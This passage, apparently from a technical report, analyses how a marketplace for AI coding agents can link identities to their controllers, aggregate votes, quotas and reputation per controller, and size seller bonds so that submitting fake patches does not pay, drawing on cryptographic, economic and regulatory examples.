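Aggregation creates a list of which agents share a controller, and that list is sensitive even if it contains no names. A company may not want competitors to know that it runs both the agent buying parts and the agent hiring engineers. A security researcher may want to report faults under a name that clients cannot connect to paid work. Lin and colleagues keep the user's legal name off the blockchain, but the user's contract publicly lists all the user's agents, so anyone who identifies the owner of one agent also learns who owns the others.

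A zero-knowledge proof can also hide a person's name from the marketplace. In the scheme that Lin and colleagues use, an approved institution checks a person's documents and issues a signed credential. The holder can then prove facts such as being over 18 or not being under sanctions without revealing the rest. But this is not enough to count controllers, because someone who proves only that they are a verified human can do so for a thousand different agents.

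The marketplace also needs a tag that stays the same for each person. One option is t = H(s, m), where H is a hash function, s is a secret tied to the person's credential and m is the marketplace's name. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the holder computed t correctly from a valid credential. All of a person's agents share one tag at a given marketplace, but they have a different tag at another marketplace, which cannot match the two. Friedman and Resnick's single pseudonym per "arena" works similarly.

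Using a different tag in each marketplace prevents marketplaces from combining a seller's records, which protects honest and banned sellers alike. Marketplaces need a shared tag to link a controller's bad record from one to the next, but that would also let them track everyone else. As a compromise, they could share tags only after a serious fault has been established. The holder would have to agree to this on joining, because the marketplace cannot compute the shared tag without the holder's secret.

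Someone who loses the phone that holds their secret needs a new credential, and the new secret produces a new tag. People can therefore get a clean record by reporting a loss, unless the institution links the replacement to the old tag, which requires keeping some information about them.

A proof can only confirm what the institution signed. If a nominee enrolled honestly and then rented out the credential, a valid proof will lead to the wrong conclusion about control. A proof also cannot reveal a side agreement like the ones between DISH and its partners. Hiding names can even make these agreements harder to find, because an investigator who sees only tags cannot look up who sits on a company's board. The marketplace could leave the names with the institution and agree in advance on when the institution will release them, for example after a court order. This keeps the names out of daily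 use but requires trusting the institution.

### Appeals, new owners and agents made by agents

A seller needs a way to contest a link before losing money over it. The marketplace should tell the seller which identities it has linked and what type of evidence it used, but not its full method, which would help others evade detection. As in the futures exemptions, sellers who share an investor could show that different staff direct their agents and that neither side sees the other's work. CME Group requires traders to file for such an exemption, which puts the burden of proof on those with a known ownership tie. Where the only evidence is similar behaviour, the marketplace should bear that burden instead. It can keep the bond locked during the appeal without slashing it.

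The marketplace can also estimate its false merges from successful appeals, though the estimate will be low because some sellers will leave rather than appeal. It can't estimate false splits this way, because a controller whose identities it failed to link has no reason to complain.

When an agent is sold, a cheat can buy a trusted name if the agent's reputation passes to the buyer without notice. The marketplace can address this by showing the date of the sale and giving earlier ratings less weight afterwards. The seller can also escape a bad record and start again if violations are attached only to the agent. *Trust Without Trusting* attaches them to the operator, so they remain when the operator registers a new agent. In the patch marketplace, the seller's bond should also stay locked until the 30 days of tests have ended for every patch delivered before the sale.

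SAGA and Binding Agent ID guard against hidden transfers by including the user in the agent's identifier, so a new owner has to register the agent again. The old owner can still sell the agent privately by handing over the keys and leaving the registration unchanged. The marketplace should therefore hold the registered owner responsible until that owner reports a transfer or theft. Ramil and colleagues provide a permission that expires on a set date and that the owner can cancel earlier. The expiry date ends a thief's access even if the owner never notices the theft.

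An agent can still be linked to a controller when another agent created it. Tomašev and colleagues extend the owner's legal identity to agents that other agents help to create. Syros and colleagues do not allow agents to register other agents, so an unregistered copy has only its parent's identity and permissions. *AI Identity* warns that one identity can still run as hundreds of copies. Counting controllers instead of active copies avoids overstating the number of participants.

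An agent that two controllers' agents create together is harder to assign, because a function that gives each identity one owner can't record both controllers. The marketplace could require one of them to accept responsibility, but they would choose the one with the most unused quota or the least to lose. The futures rule is a better model. Anyone who owns at least 10% of an account must count all its positions against their own limit, so two equal partners each count the whole account. The marketplace could likewise count the new agent in full against both controllers' limits.

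## Counting votes, quotas and reputation per controller

Once the marketplace has linked a controller's identities, it has to decide what to total across them. This could include votes, ratings, job quotas, newcomer allowances, unfinished jobs and past violations. Totals are needed under rules that would otherwise give a controller with a hundred names a hundred times the influence, but not under rules where a controller gains nothing by using many names.

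### The splitting test

Suppose a rule gives an identity with resources s an influence of w(s). The resources could be money, completed patches or anything else a controller can divide. A controller that spreads s equally over k identities has a total influence of k·w(s/k). If this is more than w(s), the controller gains influence by splitting.

Suppose a seller with 10,000 completed patches votes on the marketplace's rules. The seller can use one name, or 100 names with 100 patches each.

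| Voting rule | Votes under one name | Votes under 100 names | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per identity: w(s) = 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Square root: w(s) = √s | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Proportional: w(s) = s | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |

Proportional voting passes the test, but it lets the largest participants control the outcome. This seller would outvote 99 others with 100 patches each. Square-root voting is a compromise in which a hundred times the sales brings only ten times the votes, but a controller can gain votes by splitting its sales among several identities.

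A rule can also penalise splitting. If w(s) = s², the 100 names together have a hundredth of the influence of one name with the same total record. But this rule rewards separate controllers for pooling their records under a single name. Two sellers with 100 patches each would have 20,000 votes in total if they stayed separate and 40,000 if they pooled. Only proportional weighting gives controllers no reason to split or pool their records.

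A marketplace that knows the controllers can add up each one's resources and then apply the rule once. The seller's 100 names would share one vote under the first rule and 100 votes under the second, the square-root rule, just as if the seller had used a single name. Both rules are then safe to use, as long as the links are right. If a controller hides behind four nominees that the marketplace fails to link, it gets four votes instead of one under the first rule, but only doubles its votes under the square-root rule. One vote per controller therefore needs the most reliable links.

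### Stake weighting and the UMA vote

Many blockchain systems weight influence in proportion to stake, so they don't need to determine who controls each identity. Kleros, a service that settles disputes with juries, selects jurors this way. Sun and colleagues point out that dividing a fixed stake among several identities therefore does not increase the total chance of selection. Bittensor, a network in which validators score other participants' work, also weights by stake, but only validators with enough stake receive a permit, so the protection applies only within that group.

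Proportional weighting leaves some problems unsolved, as a disputed vote in March 2025 shows. Polymarket, a site for betting on events, settles bets through a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by staking $750, and if someone challenges it, holders of the UMA token vote. In one $7 million market, people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March and that the market resolved as "yes", although there was no official agreement. Polymarket called the result unexpected but stood by the vote and refused refunds.

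Many users suspected a single large holder of UMA tokens. ForkLog reported that this holder cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of all votes, through three accounts. The figure comes from a social media post by the journalist Colin Wu, who cited a statement on Discord, so it remains an allegation.

If the figure is right, using three accounts gave the holder no extra weight, because 5 million tokens count the same in one account. The holder had a quarter of the votes and would have needed a third of the remaining votes for a majority.

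The three accounts would matter if UMA capped voting power. Suppose no account could cast more than 10% of the votes and the holder had divided the tokens equally. Each account would have 8.3%, so the cap wouldn't limit any of them. A 10% cap per controller would apply to the full 25%. Any cap has to be applied per controller, because a controller that reaches a per-account cap can move the surplus to another account.

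*Trust Without Trusting* proposes caps of this type for an agreement among organisations that rely on a shared registry. No participant may hold more than 10% of the voting weight, and no cluster of participants with similar endorsers may hold more than 33%. If any participant or cluster exceeds its cap, the organisations get no valid result. A participant could therefore block the agreement by building up more than 10% of the weight. The patch marketplace would be safer if it ignored the excess and counted the remaining votes. A 10% cap also requires at least ten controllers, since with fewer, at least one must exceed it.

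### Ratings, quotas and unfinished jobs

The simplest way to count ratings is to allow each controller one per seller. This would reduce the 21,863 ratings from the largest linked group on BSC to at most 312. But it would also discard honest information, because a company that has bought 40 patches from a seller knows more about that seller than someone who has bought one. Weighting ratings by the square root of purchases would give the company's rating a weight of about 6.3. Because the marketplace adds up each controller's purchases before taking the square root, the company could not raise this weight to 40 by rating from 40 accounts.

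A controller with extra identities also gets more work when the marketplace assigns jobs to identities at random. In a marketplace with 1,000 identities, a controller with 20 of them gets 2% of the jobs, but it would get only about 0.1% if the marketplace chose among controllers. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) analyses this advantage in systems where members pay each other for services in an internal currency. Each member volunteers for work until it holds h units of currency. If r is its chance of earning a unit divided by its chance of needing to spend one, it can pay for a share (r − rʰ⁺¹)/(1 − rʰ⁺¹) of its requests, or h/(h + 1) when r = 1.

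Each extra identity increases r by about the same amount. For a member that stops at five units and starts with r = 0.5, the formula gives 49% with one identity, 83% with two, 95% with three and 98% with four. Kash and colleagues conclude that a modest cost per identity may be enough to deter typical users, because the benefit of each additional identity falls so quickly.

This conclusion doesn't carry over to the patch marketplace. The benefit falls in their model because the internal currency only buys services, and a member that can already pay for nearly everything has little use for more. A patch seller earns dollars, so the hundredth job is worth as much as the first. Their warning about timing is more relevant: as more members create extra identities, those with only one get less work and have more reason to create extras too. A marketplace should therefore count quotas by controller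 from the start, before extra identities become normal.

Newcomer allowances give controllers an even more direct incentive to create extra identities. Kash and colleagues note that giving each new user some starting money obviously benefits anyone who can create users. If the patch marketplace gave new sellers a $20 credit towards fees, a controller with 100 names could collect $2,000 in credit. Giving the credit once per controller removes that gain.

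Open exposure is the total value at risk in unsettled jobs or bets. Fortune (2024) described a trader who bet $45 million on a Trump victory through four Polymarket accounts. The trader probably used small transactions from several accounts to keep the price from rising too quickly. Someone looking at each account separately would have seen four positions averaging about $11 million. Polymarket contacted the trader, who agreed not to open more accounts without notice.

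In the patch marketplace, a patch counts as open exposure during its 30 days of tests. A limit of 150 open patches per identity would cap the extra gain from fakes at $15,000 before the first slashing if the controller had only one identity. The limit has to apply to the controller's total, because a controller with 20 identities could otherwise have 3,000 fakes under test and gain an extra $300,000.

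### What a reputation formula can do on its own

The marketplace will never link every identity correctly, so it helps to know how much a reputation formula can do without those links. A formula is Sybil-proof if nobody can get a better score by creating more identities. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studies which formulas have this property.

Their negative result concerns symmetric formulas, in which scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on the members' names. Traupman summarises the result as showing that every symmetric system is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks. An attacker can copy the whole network by creating one fake identity for each real member and making the fakes rate each other exactly as the real members do. Every real member, including the one with the best score, then has a fake twin with the same score. An average of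 all ratings, like the one in ERC-8004, is symmetric.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) credits Cheng and Friedman with showing that some asymmetric formulas, which treat some members differently from others, are Sybil-proof. One approach measures how much trust can flow from a particular member, such as the buyer, to a seller. Each member sets a limit on its trust in others, and the score is the maximum flow within those limits. A copied network doesn't help the attacker, because trust can flow into it only through links that honest members have extended to the attacker.

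A maximum-flow score has two weaknesses. A member can't raise its own score with fake identities, but it can lower a rival's score by withdrawing trust that the rival received through it, and this may be enough to overtake the rival. Also, if honest members extend $20 of trust to an attacker, each of the attacker's thousand identities can have a score of 20, so buyers who rely on the score could risk $20 on every one. Stannat and colleagues propose stronger requirements for systems in which members do work for one another.

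### A limit on what honest buyers can lose

*AgentValve* prevents buyers from using the same trust twice. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of trust links connect the buyer to the seller and have enough unused capacity. The money goes directly to the seller, and the system reserves the same amount of capacity on the links. Positive feedback from the buyer frees that capacity and adds a direct trust link between the buyer and seller, with capacity equal to the payment. Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved capacity.

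This limits losses because every chain from an honest buyer to an attacker must include a link between an honest member and one of the attacker's identities. If only two such links exist, each with a capacity of $10, honest buyers can have no more than $20 at risk at any moment. The attacker can create thousands of identities, and any amount of trust among them, without changing that limit.

The researchers tested a prototype of AgentValve on a network of 1,055 members and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They marked five regions as hostile and attached between 1 and 10,000 fake identities to each. They also tested two simpler policies, one based on the number of positive ratings and the other on the value of the transactions behind those ratings. Under both simpler policies, the amount that buyers could pay the attacker grew in proportion to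 the number of fake identities. With AgentValve, that amount stayed at the capacity of the links into the region.

The experiment's design made this outcome almost certain, because the simpler policies counted feedback from every fake identity and the researchers had set them to match AgentValve when there was only one. The test confirms that the program enforces its limit, but not that the limit would be low in practice, which depends on how much trust real buyers give to cheats.

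The limit also blocks honest trade. In the Ethereum network, the links had too little capacity to carry 44% of the sampled payments by any route. With chains of up to ten links and up to eight chains per payment, half of all requests succeeded. With the same settings, every payment succeeded in a denser artificial network of 8,192 members. A new marketplace, where members have few links, would therefore lose the most sales.

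The limit also applies only to one moment, and an attacker can raise it by behaving well. A seller who delivers ten honest patches to one buyer gains $1,200 of trust, and can then deliver ten fakes at once for an extra $1,000. Slow tests make this worse, because a buyer who praises a fake on the day of payment raises the seller's limit by another $120 and can't change the feedback when the integration tests fail three weeks later. If the buyer gives no feedback by a deadline, the system frees the capacity. The patch marketplace would therefore have to set the deadline later than day 30 and ask buyers to wait for the tests to finish before giving feedback.

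Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest members along the chain by paying honest sellers and then giving negative feedback. With chains of up to ten links, each dollar they pay can destroy up to nine dollars of capacity.

New sellers start with no trust, so AgentValve lets them buy some. The seller pays a non-refundable fee and gets the same amount of capacity from a "TrustRoot", a member trusted from the start. In the patch marketplace, $120 would buy enough for one sale. A cheat whose first fake gets negative feedback would lose $10 overall, so the fee deters the simplest fraud. But an honest seller would need 12 patches to earn it back, which is slightly worse than the ten-job dues in Friedman and Resnick's approach. The scheme also needs someone to choose the TrustRoots, and its guarantee depends on the TrustRoots being honest. It therefore still relies on the kind of authority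 that Douceur considered necessary, though that authority no longer has to know who controls each seller.

### Floors and caps on voting weight

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) limits votes instead of payments. In its protocol, agents decide together what to accept into a shared knowledge base. An agent's voting weight depends on its record but stays between a floor, w_min, and a cap, w_max. Newcomers start at the floor. Johnson argues that an attacker who creates m new identities therefore gains at most about m·w_min in influence.

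That amount still has no upper limit. If the floor were 0.05 and the cap were 1, 20 newcomers would match the most trusted reviewer, and 2,000 would match a hundred such reviewers. Johnson acknowledges this is a practical problem for agents, whose identities cost almost nothing. The cap also fails the splitting test, because a controller can build several strong records and keep each one below the cap. Johnson's suggested remedies include registration costs and accountability for the operator behind each agent, which amounts to aggregation by controller.

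The protocol's other rules bar newcomers from reviewing, so they should have no direct say in reviews. An attacker would then have to earn reviewing rights for each identity by making useful contributions. This takes time and effort, but a patient controller can automate much of the work. Once an identity has those rights, its weight can rise well above the floor.

Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents of seven types, including honest, lazy and malicious ones. With 40% honest agents, 82.6% of the entries the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. With 25% honest agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. The simulation supports weighting votes by past record, but it did not test the defence against Sybil attacks because none of the seven types ran several identities.

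### Records that follow the controller

Buyers need to see how a controller has behaved under all its names, but a combined score can hide a bad agent. Suppose a controller has 20 agents with ten completed jobs each, and the marketplace has slashed one of them for faking three of its jobs. A buyer who sees only separate records will find no faults in the other 19 agents. If the marketplace shows only the combined record, the buyer will see three faults in 200 jobs, or 1.5%, and may hire the agent that failed 30% of the time. The marketplace should show both records, because an agent's own record is the better guide to its skill and the controller's violations are the better guide to honesty.

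Honest controllers benefit too. If a company with a good record adds an agent, buyers already know who is responsible for it, and the marketplace can exempt it from some restrictions on newcomers.

*Trust Without Trusting* attaches an agent's violations to its operator's decentralised identifier (DID), a name whose owner proves control with a cryptographic key. An operator whose identity nobody checks can still escape its history by creating new DIDs for both itself and its agent. The registry has only dozens of agents, so the method remains untested at scale.

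A ban should also apply to the controller, blocking its existing agents and any it tries to register later. Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent may not know about a penalty and won't learn from it. The marketplace therefore has to block access directly and notify the operator, who can repair or replace the agent.

### The cost to large operators and platforms

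Counting per controller most affects people who run many agents for ordinary reasons. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BSC. Hosting platforms such as Nookplot account for part of this concentration, so per-wallet limits would often restrict their customers.

Suppose a platform hosts 300 independent sellers, and the marketplace counts them as one controller with a limit of 150 open patches. Each patch stays open for 30 days, so the average seller could deliver only one every 60 days. The platform can get each seller a separate limit by identifying them all, which would cost $6,000 at $20 per identity check. Unless the sellers use private tags that show they are distinct without giving their names, this would also reveal the platform's customer list to a marketplace that might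 want to deal with them directly.

A dishonest platform could invent customers to get more quotas. The marketplace could let platforms choose between one shared limit and separate limits for customers whose identities it can check. Small platforms may find the shared limit cheaper, while large ones will probably have to accept the checks.

A flat limit creates a different problem for a company that runs all its own agents. If the company sells 50 honest patches a day, it has 1,500 under test at any time. A limit of 150 would cut its sales to five a day and its profit by $450 a day. The marketplace could instead set the limit in proportion to the bond that the controller posts. A controller would gain nothing by splitting its bond among several identities, so this limit would hold even where the marketplace had failed to link them.

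Limits proportional to the money at risk favour rich sellers, but this matters less for sales than for votes. Putting more money at risk to sell more patches is ordinary business and gives the seller no power over anyone else's account. Votes and newcomer allowances should stay at one per controller, because a proportional rule would let the largest company write the rules for everyone.

The marketplace should also judge a hosting platform's control over votes separately from its control over sales. A platform may have no say in what its customers sell but still provide the software that votes for them by default. In that case, the marketplace should count all 300 votes as one unless the customers choose their own votes.

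## Setting the size of the bond

If a controller's limit on open patches grows with its bond, the marketplace must set the bond required for each patch. It can use what a seller expects to make on one patch to calculate the smallest bond that deters cheating and the largest that honest sellers will accept.

### The smallest bond that deters cheating

Let b be the bond on one patch, and suppose the marketplace takes all of it whenever it establishes a fault. An honest seller earns a surplus of m and loses the bond by mistake with probability f, so it expects m − fb. A cheat earns an extra g and loses the bond with probability p, so it expects m + g − pb. Honest work pays better if

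b > g/(p − f).

In the patch marketplace, m is $10 and g is $100. Suppose the integration tests lead to slashing for 25% of fakes and 0.5% of honest patches. The smallest bond that deters a fake is $100/(0.25 − 0.005), or about $408. The cost of tying up the money does not affect this figure, because honest sellers and cheats both post the bond.

If a seller found at fault must also return the price R, it loses b + R, and the minimum bond falls by R. With a $120 refund, a bond of about $288 is enough. The bond can be smaller only if the seller pays the refund on top of it, since a refund paid out of the bond costs the seller nothing extra. A dishonest seller may also have spent the money by the time the tests fail. The marketplace can guarantee the refund by holding the payment for 30 days, but the held payment then works like a larger bond.

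### The largest bond an honest seller will accept

Locking up money has a cost, which is the interest on a loan or the return the seller could have earned elsewhere. Call this r per year and the lock time T, in years. An honest seller expects m − fb − rTb and takes part only if

b ≤ m/(f + rT).

Locking a bond for 30 days at 8% a year costs 0.66% of its value, and false slashes cost another 0.5% on average, so honest work is worthwhile only if the bond is at most about $864. Any bond between $408 and $864 also deters cheating by sellers who could do the work honestly. Sellers who could never produce a real patch choose between cheating and not selling. Their expected profit from cheating is $110 − pb − rTb, which falls below zero once the bond exceeds about $429.

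The range depends heavily on the detection probability, as the following table shows.

| Detection probability | Smallest bond that deters | Cost to an honest seller per patch | Surplus left from $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $202 | $2.34 | $7.66 |
| 25% | $408 | $4.72 | $5.28 |
| 15% | $690 | $7.98 | $2.02 |
| 5% | $2,222 | $25.72 | −$15.72 |

No bond works at 5%. Cheaper capital would not help enough, because false slashes alone limit the bond to m/f, or $2,000. A compromise bond of $1,000 would make matters worse, because an honest seller would lose about $1.58 a patch and leave, while a cheat would still earn about $53 and stay.

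Combining the two limits gives the lowest detection probability at which any bond can work:

p ≥ f + (g/m)(f + rT).

For the patch marketplace this is about 12%. It is so high because a fake brings in ten times an honest seller's surplus (g/m = 10), so every cent the bond costs honest sellers counts ten times. Raising the price helps because it increases m and leaves g unchanged. With detection at 5%, honest sellers could carry the $2,222 bond if buyers were willing to pay about $136 instead of $120.

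Small changes in the other numbers can also leave no bond size that works. If the false-slash rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the smallest useful bond is $435 and the largest acceptable one is $376. If the tests take 90 days instead of 30, the largest acceptable bond falls to $404, just short of the $408 needed, so longer tests are worth having only if they also catch more fakes.

The marketplace should set the bond above $408, because its estimate of p will be uncertain. If it submits 100 known fakes and the tests catch 25, the true rate could plausibly be between about 18% and 34%. A bond of about $590 would still deter cheating at the low end of that range. It would cost an honest seller $6.83 a patch and leave $3.17. A larger trial would narrow the range and might allow a smaller bond, which would reduce the cost to honest sellers.

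### Heavier penalties or better checks

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the penalty. If the offender is indifferent to risk, only the chance multiplied by the size matters. An authority could then check half as often, double the fine and deter just as many offences. Becker saw an advantage in replacing checks with higher fines, because a fine only moves money from one party to another, while police and courts use up resources. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to very large fines and very few checks.

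By this reasoning, the patch marketplace could reduce its testing until it caught only 5% of fakes and require a $2,222 bond. But honest sellers have to post the bond too, whereas only convicted offenders pay a fine. The larger bond costs an honest seller about $21 more per patch than the $408 bond, so the marketplace would have to save more than that on testing. It would also have to pass the saving on to sellers, whose surplus is only $10.

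The right bond size depends on sellers' attitudes to risk. A smaller bond is enough to deter a risk-averse seller, but an honest seller who is equally risk-averse will refuse even a bond well below $864. A company with thousands of patches can treat false slashes as a steady cost of about half a percent. Someone who sells ten patches a year will probably never suffer one, but a single false slash of a $590 bond would wipe out almost six years of their surplus. Large bonds with rare checks therefore suit big controllers better than small ones.

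### One bond behind several open jobs

Suppose one $408 bond backs ten open patches. A seller who fakes all ten gains an extra $1,000 and can lose only $408, even if the tests catch every one. With 150 patches under test, the seller could gain $15,000 while risking the same $408.

Requiring a separate bond for each patch solves the problem but ties up about $61,000. A shared pool can be smaller if the tests catch each fake independently of the others. They would then catch 37 or 38 of 150 fakes on average and almost never more than 55. If the marketplace took $500 per fault from a $20,000 pool, a seller who faked all 150 patches would expect to lose about $18,200, which is more than the gain. With the same pool, an honest seller would pay about $3.38 a patch in false slashes and capital costs, compared with $5.79 with separate $500 bonds.

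Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI agents, though, because one program may produce all 150 fakes with the same trick, and the tests may then catch all of them or none. In that case the seller has a 25% chance of losing $20,000, an expected loss of $5,000, and comes out about $10,000 ahead by faking everything. Deterring this takes a pool of a little over $61,000, so sharing the bond saves nothing.

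The marketplace could settle the question by submitting batches of patches that share a hidden flaw. If the tests catch some patches in a batch and miss others, a smaller pool may be safe. Until the marketplace has that evidence, it should require a full bond for every open patch. A seller should also have to refill the pool after a slashing before taking new work, because a seller with an empty pool has no bond left to lose on further fakes. For the same reason, the seller must not be able to pledge the money to a second marketplace, where another fault could use it up first.

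### How reputation and the bond interact

A seller who plans to stay in business has more to lose than the bond. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more work as its rating improves and its record lengthens. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor record. It must stake a fixed fraction of the value it handles. It loses the whole stake if it steals and never loses it otherwise, so in this model p is 1 and f is 0.

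The researchers first work out how large the stake must be if the agent ignores the future. Let θ be the share of each dollar handled that the agent can steal, φ its honest fee, a the cost of capital per period, c the cost of starting again, and v the largest volume of work an agent can attract. Theft never pays in the current period if the stake, per dollar handled, exceeds

(θ − φ − c/v)/(1 − a).

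The paper's sample values include θ = 0.7, φ = 0.06 and c/v = 0.05. With a = 0.03, the agent must stake about 61 cents per dollar. Counting the loss of future business lowers the stake to about 8 cents, using the formula for a very persistent reputation and assuming a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. But that formula describes a limiting case in which an agent that starts again never rebuilds its business. If a new identity can recover quickly, losing the old one deters less and the stake has to be larger.

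A better reputation brings in more honest work, but it can also make cheating more tempting because it increases the amount the agent can steal at once. Without a stake, the temptation grows with the volume of work if θ > φ/(1 − β), where β is today's value of a dollar earned next period. In the patch marketplace, a fake earns $110 immediately, while honest work in its place earns $10 every 30 days and takes about 11 months to match the fake. As the business grows, a seller who expects to close within a few months becomes more tempted to cheat, while a seller with long-term plans becomes less tempted.

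The effect of a stake depends on how the one-off loss of the stake compares with the cost of funding it for as long as the agent stays honest. Gatta and colleagues show that a stake strengthens the discipline of reputation when a < 1 − β. When a > 1 − β, the funding cost exceeds the loss, and a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of work. In their limiting case, though, this never makes an honest agent cheat as long as the fee still covers the cost of the stake, because the temptation increases only for agents that are still clearly better off being honest.

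A seller that discounts future income at the rate its capital could earn elsewhere is close to the boundary between these cases. If the business might close, β is lower, and the seller moves into the range where a stake helps. Stakes are therefore most useful for short-lived sellers, which reputation restrains least.

The model does not cover stakes so large that they cost more than the fee. The researchers suggest that such stakes could encourage cheating, but they leave the analysis for later. The example of a $1,000 bond with a 5% detection rate shows one way this can happen, because honest sellers leave and cheats remain.

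A larger stake can also reduce the quality of honest work. In the model, good work earns more business later, but the stake reduces the profit on that business. Raising the stake therefore never makes an always-honest agent work harder, and may make it work less hard. The researchers conclude that a protocol should use the smallest stake that prevents cheating. This result may not hold for patches, because the model's honest agents can never lose their stake. A patch seller can lose its bond through a careless mistake, so a larger bond gives it a reason to test its patches more thoroughly.

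### A stake several times the value of the job

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which agents from different owners write shared rules and do paid work. An agent stakes 1,000 token units when it registers and a further amount when it takes a job. The default penalties are small, such as 50 units for missing a deadline and 500 for running code that does not match the registered version.

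Their calculation for real use applies the same principle as the patch marketplace's minimum bond and gives far larger amounts. A $100,000 project requires a stake of $376,259, or $1,128,778 with the threefold safety margin they recommend. If a token unit were worth one dollar, even the lower figure would be 376 times the registration stake. The registration stake has a different purpose, which is to make extra identities expensive. But a developer who copied the prototype's default stake and relied on it to secure a $100,000 project would have almost no protection.

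Imperfect detection explains only part of the high figure. The calculation assumes that three checkers review the work and catch cheating about 80% of the time. Even if a cheat could take the project's entire value, a stake of about $124,000 would be enough if it were slashed in full. The published amount is three times that, which implies that a fault costs the agent at most about a third of its stake. Slashing a larger share for each fault would reduce the amount each agent must lock up.

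The amounts also depend on untested assumptions. Ruan and Zhang assume that 90% of agents would be willing to collude in an open system and that the registration stake reduces this to 12%. If the three checkers always make the same mistakes, the required stake rises to $631,145. The paper describes a planned experiment with up to 1,000 agents but reports no results.

Capital costs make the recommended stake hard to use. At 8% a year, locking $1,128,778 for 30 days costs about $7,400, so an agent with a 7% profit margin on the project would lose money even if it were never falsely slashed. Using five checkers instead of three reduces the stake, before the safety margin is added, to $324,293. That saves an agent only about $340 in capital costs over 30 days, so the two extra checks are worthwhile only if they cost less than that. They probably would for work that an agent can repeat in a few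 minutes, but not for a project that takes expensive computing to check.

### Sellers who cannot afford the bond

A penalty has little effect on someone who cannot pay it. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines people and firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they may cause. They can lose only what they have, so they take too little care, engage in too much risky activity and have less reason to buy insurance. Suppose the patch marketplace fined sellers after a failed test instead of requiring a bond. A seller with only $150 would treat a $408 fine as a $150 fine. The fine would add about $37 to its expected loss from cheating, far less than the $100 gain. A rich controller can limit its losses in the same way by selling through a company with no assets.

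A bond prevents this by collecting the money first, but it excludes honest sellers who don't have it. If the bond is $408, a seller with $1,000 could have only two patches open at a time. That allows two sales every 30 days, for a total surplus of about $10.56. A seller making five sales a day would need about $61,000 for bonds.

High borrowing costs exclude other honest sellers. A $408 bond is worth posting for an honest seller only if capital costs less than about 24% a year. At 40%, which someone might pay on a credit card or overdraft, the largest bond worth posting is $264. So if a large company and a freelancer do equally good work at the same production cost, the bond may be worth posting only for the company.

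The best field evidence on who leaves comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. Producers there must plug their wells and clean up when they finish, but a small firm could go bankrupt and leave the cost to the state. From 2001, Texas required all producers to post a bond or similar security, which many had previously avoided by paying a small annual fee. Judson Boomhower studied this change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). The requirement took effect when each firm next renewed its annual permit, and renewal dates were spread across the year for unrelated reasons, so he could compare firms already covered with similar firms not yet covered.

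An earlier working-paper version of the study reports that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately. Most of those that left were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4% on average. The largest 20%, which produced most of the oil and gas, did not cut production. Environmental outcomes improved sharply, including those related to groundwater pollution.

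These exits were partly intended. Some firms had probably been profitable only because they expected others to pay for the clean-up. But not all the firms that left had poor records, although such records were more common among them, so some careful producers may have left because they lacked the money. The patch marketplace could check for this when it raises its bond. If sellers who leave had about as many faulty patches as those who stay, the bond is excluding poorer sellers rather than dishonest ones.

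Texas also shows how a shared bond can favour large firms. State law let a firm cover all its wells with one bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. A firm with 10 wells therefore posted $2,500 per well, and one with 99 posted about $505. Firms could instead post $2 per foot of well depth, which was cheaper for a firm with a few shallow wells. The patch marketplace would give large sellers the same advantage if it let them use one bond for several jobs but required newcomers to post one for each patch.

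The Texas results probably understate how easily an agent seller could avoid the rule, because a well stays where it is and the state knows which firm operates it. But a patch seller who loses a bond can try to return through a nominee, so the bond on each new patch has to be large enough by itself unless the marketplace is good at linking identities to their controllers.

### Making the bond cheaper to post

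A seller can avoid locking up the full bond by paying a premium to a surety, a company that promises to pay if the seller defaults. At a premium of 3% a year, covering a $408 bond for 30 days costs about $1, and the largest acceptable bond rises from $864 to about $1,340. A freelancer who would otherwise have to borrow at 40% gains even more.

A surety bond deters a seller only if the surety can recover the money from the seller after a fault. Otherwise a cheat risks only the premium. Sureties check their customers' finances and records, and they often ask poorer ones for collateral, so a surety may not help sellers who can't afford to post a bond themselves. In construction, the US Small Business Administration promises to cover 80% to 90% of a surety's losses on bonds for eligible small contractors. A marketplace could offer a similar guarantee for newcomers, but it would have to cover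 the losses when its screening failed. Sureties are unlikely to accept a seller whose controller they can't identify, which gives honest sellers another reason to agree to identity checks.

Unlike a bond, insurance normally makes the insurer bear the loss. This can compensate a buyer whose losses are larger than the bond, but it weakens the seller's reason to behave. A cheat must still lose at least $408 of its own money when caught, so the insurance has to leave that much uncovered. Tomašev and colleagues suggest premiums that depend on the risk of an agent's role and tasks, and they would let insurers keep agents with weak controls out of the market. In a 2005 paper, Shavell found that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and can reduce care when they can't. A patch insurer would therefore need access to the seller's tests. A questionnaire about safety practices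 would not be enough, because a cheat could give the same answers as an honest seller.

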